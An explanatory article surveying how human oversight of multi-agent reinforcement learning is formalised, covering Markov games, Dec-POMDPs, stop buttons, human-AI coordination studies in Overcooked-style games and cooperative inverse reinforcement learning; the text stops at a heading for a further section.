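# Human oversight of multi-agent reinforcement learning: how the problem is formulated and why it is hard

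## Markov games, partial information and the places a person can occupy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its later choices to collect more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning applies this method to several programs, called agents, that share an environment. Its applications include traffic-light control, vehicle fleet management and strategy games such as StarCraft and Dota 2, according to the survey *Deep multiagent reinforcement learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022).

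Human oversight here means that a person watches, judges, permits, corrects or stops what the agents do. This is harder than overseeing a single program, partly because the agents adapt to one another as well as to the person, so correcting one agent changes the conditions under which the others learn. Often neither the agents nor the person can see everything that happens. To state these difficulties exactly, researchers model the situation as a mathematical game and specify the person's place in it.

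### A single agent

A Markov decision process, ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩, describes the simplest case, which has one agent and no person. S is the set of states the environment can be in, and A is the set of actions available to the agent. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35 per cent as much as the same reward now. For a cart in a warehouse, the state might be the position of the cart and of every parcel, the actions its possible movements, and the reward 1 for each delivery.

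"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The standard model also assumes that the agent observes the full state and that T and R are stationary, meaning they stay constant over time.

A policy, π, is a rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The value of a state under a policy, V(s), is the average return of an agent that starts in s and follows the policy. The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest value. Q(s, a) is the average return of an agent that starts in s, takes action a, and then follows the policy.

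Q-learning, the best-known method for this task, needs no prior knowledge of T or R. The agent keeps a table with one estimate Q(s, a) for each state and action, and after every step it corrects the entry for the action that it has just taken:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose an action ends the task at once, its current estimate is 0.4, the reward is 1, and α is 0.1. The new estimate is 0.4 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.46. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes picks one at random because it can't correct the estimate of an action it never tries. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, notes that these estimates provably converge for a single agent that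 observes the full state, given enough exploration and a learning rate that shrinks suitably.

### Several agents

A Markov game has the components ⟨N, S, {Aᵢ}, T, {Rᵢ}, γ⟩, where N is the set of players and each player i has its own set of actions Aᵢ and its own reward function Rᵢ. At every step all players act at the same time, and the next state and every player's reward depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all their choices. Game theorists call this model a "stochastic game", which the blog post *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* traces to a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley. The game is a team game if all players receive the same reward and a zero-sum game if one side's gain is the other's loss. Many real situations lie in between.

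With several players, it is no longer obvious what counts as a solution. Papers often state the aim as "each agent maximises its own return". *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* objects that this is ill-posed because one agent's return depends on the policies of the others, so nobody can tell from a single policy whether it achieves the aim. The usual fix is to define the solution over the joint policy π = (π₁, …, πₙ), the collection of all players' policies. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no player i can raise its expected return by changing only πᵢ while the others keep their policies.

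The condition is weaker than it may sound, as a very small team game shows. In the matching game two agents, a and b, each choose 0 or 1, once, and both receive the following reward:

| | b chooses 0 | b chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **a chooses 0** | 1 | 0 |
| **a chooses 1** | 0 | 1 |

"Both choose 0" and "both choose 1" are equally good Nash equilibria, since an agent that switched alone would reduce the reward from 1 to 0. Nothing in the rules favours either, so the agents need a convention, which is one of several equally good ways to coordinate and works only if everyone follows it. The game has a third equilibrium, in which each agent tosses a fair coin. If one agent tosses a coin, both of the other's choices earn ½ on average, so neither agent can improve by itself, although together they could earn 1.

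Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied this game with a reward of 10 in place of 1 and introduced the distinction between independent learners and joint action learners, which much of the later literature relies on. An independent learner estimates the value of its own actions only and treats the other agents as part of the environment, so its table for the matching game has two entries. A joint action learner estimates the value of every joint action, so its table has four entries, and it must observe what the other agent did. With ten agents and five actions each, a joint action learner needs 9,765,625 entries for each state, while an independent learner needs five.

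When both agents explore purely at random, each independent learner's estimates for its two actions approach 5, halfway between 0 and 10, because the partner matches half the time. These estimates are correct, but they give the learner no basis for choosing between the actions. Claus and Boutilier then had the agents favour actions with higher estimates, more strongly over time. Over 100 trials, the independent learners coordinated quickly, and each of the two equilibria emerged about half the time, depending on chance early in the trial. Joint action learners did only somewhat better. To choose an action, a joint action learner averages its four estimates over its beliefs about what the partner will do, and the result is roughly the estimate that an independent learner learns directly.

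The problem underlying these results does not arise with a single agent. Let p be the probability that b chooses 0. For a, choosing 0 is worth p and choosing 1 is worth 1 − p. When p is 0.7, a does best to choose 0. If b's learning lowers p to 0.3, a does better to choose 1, but a's estimates still reflect the earlier experience. The reward table has not changed, but the environment a experiences has, because it includes b, and b is learning. This is called non-stationarity, and Wong and colleagues describe it as a moving-target problem. It affects both agents. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the model and notes that each agent influences the learning process of the others as well as the environment.

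Q-learning is guaranteed to converge with one agent, but non-stationarity removes that guarantee. According to Amato, it is still unknown which assumptions make independent Q-learning converge, and to what. Even with perfect value estimates, agents may fail to coordinate. If two independent learners each rate actions 0 and 1 equally, their Q-tables don't show which pairs of actions match, so the agents may keep choosing mismatched actions for as long as they break ties separately.

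### Partial information

So far every player has seen the full state. The standard model for a team whose members see less is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, with components ⟨N, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, γ⟩. The whole team shares one reward function, R. Oᵢ is the set of observations player i can receive. The observation function O gives the probability of each combination of observations, given the joint action and the resulting state. Some authors add a horizon, the number of steps before the task ends.

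Because a single observation may say little about the state, a policy in a Dec-POMDP usually maps a player's whole history of actions and observations to its next action. Amato warns that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse. More important for oversight, each policy may use only that player's own history. A variant of the matching game shows how this limits the team. Someone tosses a fair coin, and the team earns 1 only if both agents choose the number on the coin. Agent a sees the coin, but agent b does not. They can earn at most ½ on average, which they do if a follows the coin and b always picks the same number. If a could send b one free and reliable message, they would earn 1 every time. In general, free, instant and noiseless communication turns a Dec-POMDP into a problem for a single central controller. Without it, finding the best joint policy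 is far harder than solving a Markov decision process of similar size.

The most common way to train such teams is centralised training for decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm may use information that no single agent has, such as the true state or the other agents' policies. During execution, each agent acts on its own observations. A person may therefore take part in training but not execution, or the reverse.

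Developers now train teams of language models, the systems behind chatbots, in the same way as teams of robots and game-playing agents. The September 2026 revision of Amato's text describes two papers from that year in which Liu and colleagues formulate such a team as a Dec-POMDP. Each model's observation is the prompt it receives, its action is its complete response, and all the models share one reward. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, names the Agent Swarm of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 model as the clearest public example of trained coordination. Moonshot reports up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps, figures that Zhang does not treat as independently reproduced. Because such a system can start and dismiss agents while it works, Zhang extends the Dec-POMDP to let the set of agents change, and treats the division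 of credit among them as a separate problem.

### Where the person stands

A person can give a learning team feedback, give it permission, intervene or interrupt, but everyday language does not clearly separate these actions. A head cook with two trainees at one stove might do all four. If she tastes the soup after the meal and tells them it was too salty, she gives feedback, which can affect only what they do next time. If a trainee asks whether to add the cream and waits for her nod, she gives permission by nodding. If she takes the spoon from a trainee's hand and stirs the pan herself, she intervenes, and her action replaces his while the cooking goes on. If she calls out a signal at which the trainees turn down the gas and stand back until she releases them, she interrupts them. An interruption is a kind of intervention that puts the agents on a fixed routine for a while instead of correcting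 a single movement.

The formal models place the person in one of five positions, and each position alters a different part of the game.

A person may be a teammate. The set of players N then includes a human with her own actions and observations, and the other components keep their meaning. The designer loses control over one part of the joint policy, because no training algorithm can set the person's policy, and usually nobody knows it in advance. In the matching game, for example, an agent that has settled on 0 with a copy of itself earns nothing with a person who always chooses 1. If the person's behaviour is fixed, the agents can treat her as part of the environment, with her habits absorbed into T and R. Amato points out that fixing the policies of all the other players reduces one agent's problem to a single-agent one. If the person adapts to the agents while they adapt to her, each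 agent's environment becomes non-stationary again.

Sometimes the person holds the goal, so the reward depends on something she knows and the agents do not. R(s, a) then becomes R(s, a, g), where g is what she wants. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of ignorance. Under partial observability, a player sees only part of the state. Under incomplete information, the players lack common knowledge of the game itself, and a Bayesian game models this by giving them beliefs about what they do not know. The goal-holder's case becomes ordinary partial observability if g is made part of the state and only the person observes it, which changes S, R and the observation function together. The coin variant of the matching game already has this form, with the person in the place of agent a. If the person and the agents also share the reward, the model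 is an assistance game.

A supervisor who answers requests changes the action sets and the transition function. *The Oversight Game* (2025) gives a minimal version with one agent and one person. An already trained system proposes an action, then the agent chooses "play" or "ask" while the person simultaneously chooses "trust" or "oversee". If the agent asks and the person oversees, a process that the person controls begins. Otherwise the proposed action goes ahead. By design, the person cannot override an agent that plays. This represents settings where forced intervention is impractical or impossible, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask. The two players have separate reward functions, which makes this a Markov game but not necessarily a team game. With a second agent, the person would also have to decide whose request to answer.

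An operator with a stop button changes the policy that selects an agent's actions but leaves every component of the game unchanged. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017), each agent has its own button and fallback policy. When someone presses the button at time t, the agent follows the fallback policy with probability θₜ and its usual policy otherwise. The probability starts below 1 so that the agent can keep exploring, and it rises towards 1 because the agent should eventually obey. Interruptions affect the other agents indirectly. If an operator often holds a at 0 in the matching game, an independent learner b will find that 0 brings a high reward, although nobody has interrupted b. For interventions that replace a single action, *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep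 Reinforcement Learning* (Arabneydi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) sets the executed action to φ times the human's action plus (1 − φ) times the agent's, where φ is either 0 or 1.

A judge of behaviour changes the reward from which the agents learn and leaves the executed action alone. In the formulation of Arabneydi and colleagues, which they illustrate with simulated drones that defend a restricted area, the learning target r + γQ(s′, a′) becomes r + r_H + γQ(s′, a′), where r_H is the reward that the person gives. This added term is less dependable than the reward function of a textbook game. Arabneydi and colleagues warn that human feedback can be inconsistent, for reasons that include mood, motivation and personal bias, and that it can mislead the agents. Feedback on a team can also be correct without indicating which agent should change, as when a judge sees one agent choose 0 and the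 other choose 1 and marks the result as bad.

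## The human as a teammate whose behaviour the agents do not know

When a person joins a team of trained agents, the joint policy becomes (π_H, π₁, …, πₙ), where π_H is the person's policy, which the designers cannot train. Let J(π_H, π₁, …, πₙ) be the team's expected return. Agents that maximise J with one person may do badly with another, so designers have to assume a distribution of human policies and maximise the average of J over it. The agents' performance depends on how closely the assumed policies resemble those of real people. Unlike in an assistance game, the goal is common knowledge.

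If the human's policy is fixed but unknown, it can be a hidden parameter in the model. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses a hidden-parameter Markov decision process, in which the transition and reward functions depend on the partner's unobserved strategy, z. The agent infers z from the partner's actions. The model also allows z to change during a task.

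A person who adapts is harder to model, because whatever the agent does to suit her may change what she does next. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) models her with an interactive partially observable Markov decision process. Each state includes the state of the environment and a model of the partner, which consists of her beliefs and the policy that follows from them. Her beliefs may be about the agent, whose beliefs may be about her, and so on indefinitely, so the researchers limit the nesting to a fixed depth. A level-0 player reasons only about the environment, a level-1 player reasons about a level-0 partner, and a level-2 player reasons about a level-1 partner.

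### Formal accounts of human help

Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022), in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, start from a Dec-POMDP and add the person only after training. During training, N agents learn policies that maximise the shared reward R(S, π₁(o₁), …, π_N(o_N)). At test time a person arrives with an observation function O_h, which maps the state S to what she sees, o_h. A hybrid policy h takes her observation, agent i's observation and agent i's trained policy, and returns an action for agent i:

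h : (o_h, oᵢ, πᵢ) → aᵢ

If she helps agent 1, the problem is to find the h₁ that maximises

R(S, h₁(o_h, o₁, π₁), π₂(o₂), …, π_N(o_N))

Tucker and colleagues call this human-assisted decision-making. The person has observations but no actions of her own. She supplies information, and the agent's trained policy still determines how the agent responds to it.

The agent's network was not trained to take advice, so Tucker and colleagues train a probe, a small second network that predicts a property such as "another car is near" from the internal activations of the agent's network. When the person reports the property, a program shifts the activations step by step until the probe's output matches the report, and the rest of the agent's network computes an action from the altered activations. This works only for properties the agent's network already represents. In the coin variant of the matching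 game, it could help an agent that can no longer see the coin, but not one that never saw a coin in training.

In a road junction simulated by Tucker and colleagues, two cars crossed without colliding in 86 per cent of trials when one of them could not see nearby cars. When the missing information was restored, the median over five trained teams exceeded 99 per cent. In a grid game, a "parent" agent had to reach a stationary "child" agent that told it where to go. When the child had a false reading of its own position, the parent never reached it without a correction, but did so in up to 80 per cent of trials with one. The paper reports no human participants in these tests. The corrections came from the true state of the simulation, so the results are for an adviser who sees the relevant facts and never errs.

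The formulation of Arabneydi and colleagues, from 2025, brings the person into training as well. It describes n agents with a joint state xₜ, a joint action uₜ, joint observations oₜ, and random disturbances wₜ and vₜ:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ)

oₜ = z(xₜ, vₜ)

uₜⁱ = gⁱ(o₁ⁱ, …, oₜⁱ, u₁ⁱ, …, uₜ₋₁ⁱ)

The first line gives the dynamics and the second the observations. The third makes the information structure decentralised, as in a Dec-POMDP, since agent i uses only its own history. The team maximises the expected value of

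(1/n) Σₜ Σᵢ γᵗ⁻¹ rⁱ(xₜ, uₜ)

Human input changes each rule gⁱ into a rule g_Hⁱ. Ideally, the agents reach the same optimal values as they would without the person, but faster.

This model specifies what every agent sees but has no counterpart to O_h, so it leaves open what the person sees, although this limits how good her advice can be. Arabneydi and colleagues list what, where, when and how much feedback to give as unsolved questions. Their algorithm also avoids part of the decentralised problem by assuming that an estimator recovers the state, and then using one equation for the value of the joint state, as a central controller would. In their drone example, a fixed rule sends each defending drone to the nearest attacker, and the drone then needs only its position relative to that attacker.

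Two programs stood in for the person during training. Performance improved when they gave advice 20 per cent of the time instead of 10, but with advice 100 per cent of the time, which amounts to pure imitation, the agents did poorly in new configurations. At test time, a human expert helped five trained drones face three attackers, two of them decoys. The drones failed alone but succeeded with the expert's help. Few studies put a real person in charge of several agents as this one does, but it tested only one scenario with one expert.

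The earlier *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier et al., 2017) treats the agent as a black box, a function L that receives a state and a reward and returns an action. The person is a function H : X_in → X_out, which receives information of any type and returns advice of any type. A protocol program connects both to the environment and can change the state the agent observes, the action that reaches the environment, or the reward the agent receives. Because the program uses only the agent's inputs and outputs, it works with any learning algorithm, but the agent cannot ask informative questions and the person cannot fit her advice to what the agent has already learned.

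The protocol view yields a guarantee that the other two formulations lack. Suppose the person's estimates of the action values, Q_H, are never wrong by more than β, and the program blocks every action whose estimate is more than 2β below her highest estimate. The best action is never blocked, because its estimate is at most β too low and any other action's estimate is at most β too high. An allowed action can be at most 4β worse than the best, since the rule tolerates a gap of 2β and each of the two estimates can be wrong by β. Abel and colleagues state this bound for the value of the agent's whole policy, but their proof covers only single actions. Losses of 4β at every step can add up to 4β/(1 − γ), or 40β when γ is 0.9.

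The premise may fail when several agents are learning. In the matching game, suppose the person's estimates for agent a are exact while b chooses 0, with action 0 worth 1 and action 1 worth nothing. With β = 0.1, the program blocks action 1. If b then learns to choose 1, a can earn a reward only by taking the blocked action. Abel and colleagues consider one agent in a fully observed environment and leave several agents to future work. In their experiment with a simple ball-catching game, a program blocked actions in place of a person.

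### Why agents trained with copies of themselves fail with people

In self-play, an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. This method has produced superhuman players of two-player zero-sum games, where an opponent who departs from the equilibrium cannot reduce the expected reward of an agent that plays its equilibrium strategy. In a cooperative game, however, the agent and its teammate share one reward, so a teammate who departs from the equilibrium can reduce the reward of both.

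The matching game shows how much this lowers the team's reward. Suppose self-play leads each agent to settle on 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the person always chooses 1. A single agent then matches her with probability ½. Now suppose n agents play with her, and the team earns 1 only if everyone chooses the same number. Agents that trained together share a convention, so they all match her with probability ½. If they trained separately, that probability falls to (½)ⁿ, or about 3 per cent for five agents and 0.1 per cent for ten.

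A person who can adapt to the agents solves only part of the problem. With one agent, she can watch a round and then choose the same number. With n separately trained agents, she can match them all only if they happen to agree with one another, which has probability 2 × (½)ⁿ, or about 6 per cent for five agents. If the agents adapt too, they and the person may keep failing to match. For example, if an agent starts with 0 and the person with 1, and each copies the other's last choice, they swap numbers every round and never match.

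Larger games contain many more conventions than the two in this example, and some have nothing to do with the task. Biswas and colleagues call two conventions incompatible if players who each follow a different one do not form a solution of the game. They trained pairs of agents in a cooking game where each team must settle on one of three recipes. The pairs succeeded in every episode with their training partners but in only 18.75 per cent of episodes with partners from other training runs. Even agents that had settled on the same recipe often failed together, which suggests that they had also learned arbitrary signals that only their training partners understood.

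### What happened when people joined the team

The cooking game is a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen, fetch and prepare ingredients, and deliver dishes for a common reward. Carroll and colleagues made it a standard test of cooperation between people and agents with *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). To address the failures of self-play, they trained the agent alongside a model of human play. Later papers, including *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming* (bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues, 2026), cite the result as evidence that such training improves joint play. Many researchers have since replaced the single human model with many varied artificial partners. Most of these partners follow fixed policies, so an agent can learn to tolerate variety without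 learning to deal with someone who responds to the agent's behaviour.

NestRL trains the agent with partners that do respond, and it builds them in levels. In a repeated matching game, for example, the level-0 partners are fixed: one always chooses 0, the other always 1. A level-1 agent trained with both learns to copy its partner's first choice. A level-2 agent trained with these followers learns to pick a number and keep to it, so the team matches from the second round on. NestRL freezes each level before training the next, which prevents agents from learning at the same time and settling into conventions that only they share.

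Biswas and colleagues prove that no level learns a signalling convention, meaning an arbitrary code incompatible with every other solution, if three assumptions hold. The assumptions are that the level-0 policies contain no such code, that lower levels stay frozen, and that each new agent maximises its average return over at least two lower-level partners, with some single policy being a best response to all of them. The proof is by induction on the levels. Because one policy can be a best response to every partner, an agent with the highest possible average must be a best response to each. It therefore forms a solution with partners that use no code, which a player with a private code could not do by definition.

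The requirement that one policy suit every partner is hard to meet. The repeated matching game fails to meet it if the first round counts, because no opening choice matches both "always 0" and "always 1". In the cooking game, an agent can wait without penalty, since a dish counts in full if the team delivers it before the deadline. The theorem is therefore best suited to tasks where a short delay doesn't reduce the reward.

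The expected roles appeared in the simulations. Level-1 agents committed to a recipe after their fixed partner in 85.5 per cent of episodes, and level-2 agents committed before their level-1 partner in 79.6 per cent. Nested training raised success with unseen adaptive partners for all six network designs that Biswas and colleagues tried, from 63 to 82 per cent for their own design and from 35 to 92 per cent for the one that gained most. The test favoured the agents, because these partners came from the same procedure as the training partners, with different random seeds. The agents coped less well with partners who could prepare only some of the recipes. When the level-2 agent first picked up an ingredient that its partner could not use, it switched in 61 per cent of episodes and succeeded in 21 per cent of those, so it recovered from a wrong first guess about 13 per cent of the time.

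In the human study, 25 participants each played ten episodes with one NestRL agent and ten with one PACE agent, the strongest of the earlier methods. Teams delivered the dish in 79.6 per cent of episodes with NestRL and 52.0 per cent with PACE (p = .024). The effect size d_z, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the individual participants' differences, was 0.48. The standard deviation was therefore about 57 percentage points, against an average advantage of 27.6, so the benefit varied greatly from person to person. Delivery rates rose within a round with NestRL and stayed flat with PACE (d_z = 0.57). Participants also rated NestRL as more adaptive, at 4.42 against 2.56 on a seven-point scale (d_z = 0.51), but their ratings of how proactive the two agents were did not differ significantly.

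NestRL assumes that people adapt by reasoning about the agent, and Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that some may adapt in other ways. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* makes no such assumption. Its method, called TALENTS, starts from recordings of varied artificial agents at play. A neural network compresses stretches of play into a few numbers from which it can predict a player's next actions, and an algorithm sorts the results into K clusters, each of which stands for a strategy. The agent then learns a response to each cluster. During play it keeps a weight w_c for every cluster c and updates the weights after each action of the partner. It first multiplies each weight by a factor that is larger the better the cluster predicted the action, and rescales the weights to sum to 1, which gives w̃_c. It then redistributes a small share α equally:

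w_c ← (1 − α) w̃_c + α/K

The redistribution, known as fixed share, helps the agent detect when the person changes strategy. Suppose the agent considers two strategies in the matching game, "mostly 0" and "mostly 1", each of which predicts its preferred number with probability 0.9. After each choice, the agent multiplies each strategy's weight by the probability that strategy gave to the choice. After the person has chosen 1 five times, the odds against "mostly 0" without redistribution are 9⁵, or 59,049, to 1. If she switches to 0, the agent needs six more observations before it gives more weight to "mostly 0". With α = 0.1, the weight of "mostly 0" never falls below 0.05, and two observations are enough. In a simulation where the partner's policy changed halfway through, an agent without redistribution failed to adjust and earned less in the second half. The mathematical guarantee for fixed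 share covers only how well the agent predicts its partner's actions and does not limit how many points the team loses.

In the human test of TALENTS, 119 people each played three four-minute rounds with one agent at a time: TALENTS; GAMMA, which also trains with generated partners but does not sort them into strategies; and a simpler agent trained on the original population. Teams scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with either alternative (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = .003). This corresponds to a partial eta squared of about 0.065, which means the choice of agent accounts for about 6.5 per cent of the variance left after the other factors in the analysis. Judging by the degrees of freedom, about 86 participants probably remained in this comparison after the researchers excluded inactive ones. Participants also found TALENTS more fluent and trustworthy than the simpler agent.

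bin Kamruddin and colleagues asked instead whether agents behave as human partners do. In their game, a person and one agent herd three to five simulated cows into a circle. Of 71 students, 62 remained in the analysis: 22 worked with an agent that followed rules derived from human herding, 20 with an agent trained by self-play, and 20 with a "human-sensitive" agent that had trained alongside the rule-based one. All three agents moved in the same way and differed only in which cow they chose. The measure was similarity to recorded pairs of humans. The type of agent had a large effect on the agents' choices of cow (partial eta squared 0.493) and on their paths (0.552). The rule-based agent resembled people most on both measures, and the self-play agent had the lowest average similarity.

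The participants' own behaviour differed much less. The type of partner had no significant overall effect on their choices (0.056) or paths (0.033), although in trials with five cows, participants made more typical choices with the rule-based agent than with the human-sensitive one. Because its rules came from human herding, the winning rule-based agent was in effect already fitted to the measure. The comparison supports using human data in training but does not establish that people herd faster or better with a humanlike partner.

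All three human studies paired one person with one agent at a time. In that setting, a convention chosen by chance fails half the time, and a flexible person can repair the failure. The studies did not test the case of n agents, where the probability of success falls as (½)ⁿ.

### Whether a high score proves cooperation

Most of this research uses a high team score as evidence of good teamwork. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) argue that the score may be high because a person is compensating for a partner who contributes little. They distinguish tasks that require cooperation from tasks that one player could finish alone. The matching game requires cooperation because neither player can earn the reward without the other. In an open Overcooked kitchen, one cook can make the soup while the other stands idle, and the score may be much the same as if they had worked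 together.

To measure cooperation directly, they describe each action by its preconditions, the facts that must hold before it, and its effects, the facts that it makes true. Two actions by different players are interdependent if the effect of the earlier one supplies a precondition of the later one:

add(aⱼ) ⊆ pre(aᵢ)

If one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, the first action makes "onion on counter" true and the second needs it to be true. This interdependence is constructive if the object is used to complete the task (here, the onion goes into a soup) and the exchange is not circular. An exchange is circular if the giver gets the object back in the same state or the receiver has already held it in that state. Excluding circular exchanges stops two cooks from raising their count of constructive interdependencies by passing one onion back and forth.

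Biswas and colleagues paired leading Overcooked agents with human participants and with learned models of people. Constructive interdependence was consistently low and did not necessarily rise with the score, and the agents often failed to respond when a partner tried to cooperate. A high score therefore does not show that the agents cooperated, but low interdependence does not prove bad teamwork either. Two cooks who divide the kitchen sensibly and keep out of each other's way may hand over nothing, and the measure does not count this coordination. The measure also needs a symbolic description of every relevant action, which is easy to write for Overcooked but harder for open-ended work.

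The objection applies to some of the human studies more than others. In the NestRL kitchen, both players must contribute an ingredient to every dish, so a delivery shows that both took part. The TALENTS study included open layouts, where an agent can raise the score by working alone. The simulated tests of TALENTS also included a layout called "forced coordination", where the two players have separate duties and neither can finish alone. TALENTS had the highest average score on the other three layouts, but on this one it scored lower than the simpler agent with all three training populations, for instance 34 points against 56.

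## The human as the only one who knows the goal

Everyone in an Overcooked kitchen knows which dishes earn points. Outside games, the person often knows what she wants and the agent does not. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled this situation as a team game, which researchers now call an assistance game. For a person, H, and one assistant, numbered 1, its components are

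⟨S, {A_H, A₁}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

Θ is the set of goals the person might have. Her actual goal, θ, is a parameter of the shared reward function R(s, a_H, a₁; θ) and stays the same throughout the game. P₀ gives the probability of each combination of starting state and goal. Both players know P₀, so it gives the assistant a prior belief about θ. At the start, only the person observes θ. At every step, both see the state, act simultaneously, and then see each other's action.

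The players share the reward, so the person benefits when the assistant learns θ, and the model needs no separate reward for teaching or learning. An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, also infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, but it assumes that she acts as if the assistant did not exist, which is false if she is trying to teach it.

### Teaching instead of acting

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person and an assistant make office supplies, and only the person knows how much each kind is worth. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.

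Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples, and the assistant expects her to maximise her immediate reward. If she makes two staples, the assistant infers that θ is below 0.5, takes the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each, it infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

| The person makes | Her reward | The assistant makes | Its reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
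| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.02 at first and gains 4.10 later. In the optimal pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). Only 11 per cent of possible goals fall in this range, so teaching raises the average total from 69 to just about 69.3.

Teaching matters more when a misunderstanding ruins the whole task. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) simulated a cooking game in which the team earns a reward of 1 only for making the recipe the person wants. When the person chose ingredients as if she were alone, the team failed up to half the time. With the optimal pair of policies, it always succeeded. In one two-recipe case, a person who wants soup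 adds tomatoes, which the sandwich does not need. If she wants the sandwich, she waits a turn, because any useful ingredient she could add might also suggest soup.

These gains depend on whether people teach. In simulations with four recipes, teams succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time when the simulated person taught. Success fell to about 70 per cent when she did not, and to about 40 per cent when her choices were also noisy. Malik and colleagues found some signs of teaching in a pilot study with real people, but they describe these findings as very preliminary.

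The assistant can also act in ways that make the person's behaviour more informative. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the assistant first commits to a policy, for example by deciding which doors in a maze to unlock, and then watches the route the person takes. Different layouts produce different routes, so in simulations the assistant estimated the reward much better than it could from a single fixed maze. This version assumes that the person knows the assistant's policy before responding.

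### From two players to one

The optimal pair of policies is hard to compute because each policy depends on the other. To infer the person's goal from her action, the assistant must consider what she would have done with a different goal, while she must consider what the assistant will infer to choose her best action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues resolve this by replacing the two players with one imaginary coordinator.

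The coordinator sees only what both players see. At each step it gives the assistant an action and the person a rule with one action for every possible goal, such as "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". The person applies the rule to her own goal, θ. If the players share one reward and can agree on their policies before she learns θ, the coordinator's best policy earns as much reward as the players' best pair of policies.

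Both players see the state and all actions, so only θ is hidden from the coordinator. The coordinator therefore faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is a Dec-POMDP with a single player. Its state is the pair (s, θ), with |S| × |Θ| possible values. This reduction requires θ to be the only private information in the game.

After each of the person's actions, the coordinator updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule. The assistant has seen the same events, so it can compute the same belief if it knows the rule the person is following. To act optimally, the assistant then needs only the current state and this belief, while the person also needs θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that designers cannot really program both players to follow an agreed policy, so the result describes the best a pair could do but doesn't show how a real pair would reach it.

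At every step, the coordinator must still choose from a very large set of combinations, each pairing one of |A_H|^|Θ| rules for the person with one of |A₁| actions for the assistant. If the person and the assistant have three actions each and there are six recipes, that makes 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 combinations.

Malik and colleagues remove the factor |A_H|^|Θ| by changing the Bellman update, the calculation that derives the value of a plan from the values of plans that start one step later. An assistant's plan σ consists of a first action a₁ and a follow-up plan v(a_H) for each action the person might take. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, so when it evaluates σ it already knows the value α of every follow-up plan for every state and goal. It can therefore calculate the person's best action for each goal without trying out all the rules she might follow:

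α_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ max Σ T(s, a_H, a₁, s′) α_{v(a_H)}(s′, θ)

The maximum runs over her actions a_H, and the sum runs over the next states s′. The search now covers only the assistant's |A₁| actions (three in the example), and Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal.

This step depends on the person having full information. The formula takes a separate maximum for every pair (s, θ), which makes sense only if she knows which pair she is in. If she couldn't tell two states apart, she would have to act the same way in both, and the separate maxima could require choices she cannot make. Assistance games in which she sees only part of the state therefore need other methods. She must also know the assistant's plan, since her best action depends on its response. She need not be perfectly rational, because the algorithm can replace the maximum with an average over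 her actions if it has a model of how their probabilities depend on their values.

With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard update took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four or more recipes, the standard update ran out of memory, while the new one solved the problem with six recipes in 0.31 seconds.

### AssistanceZero

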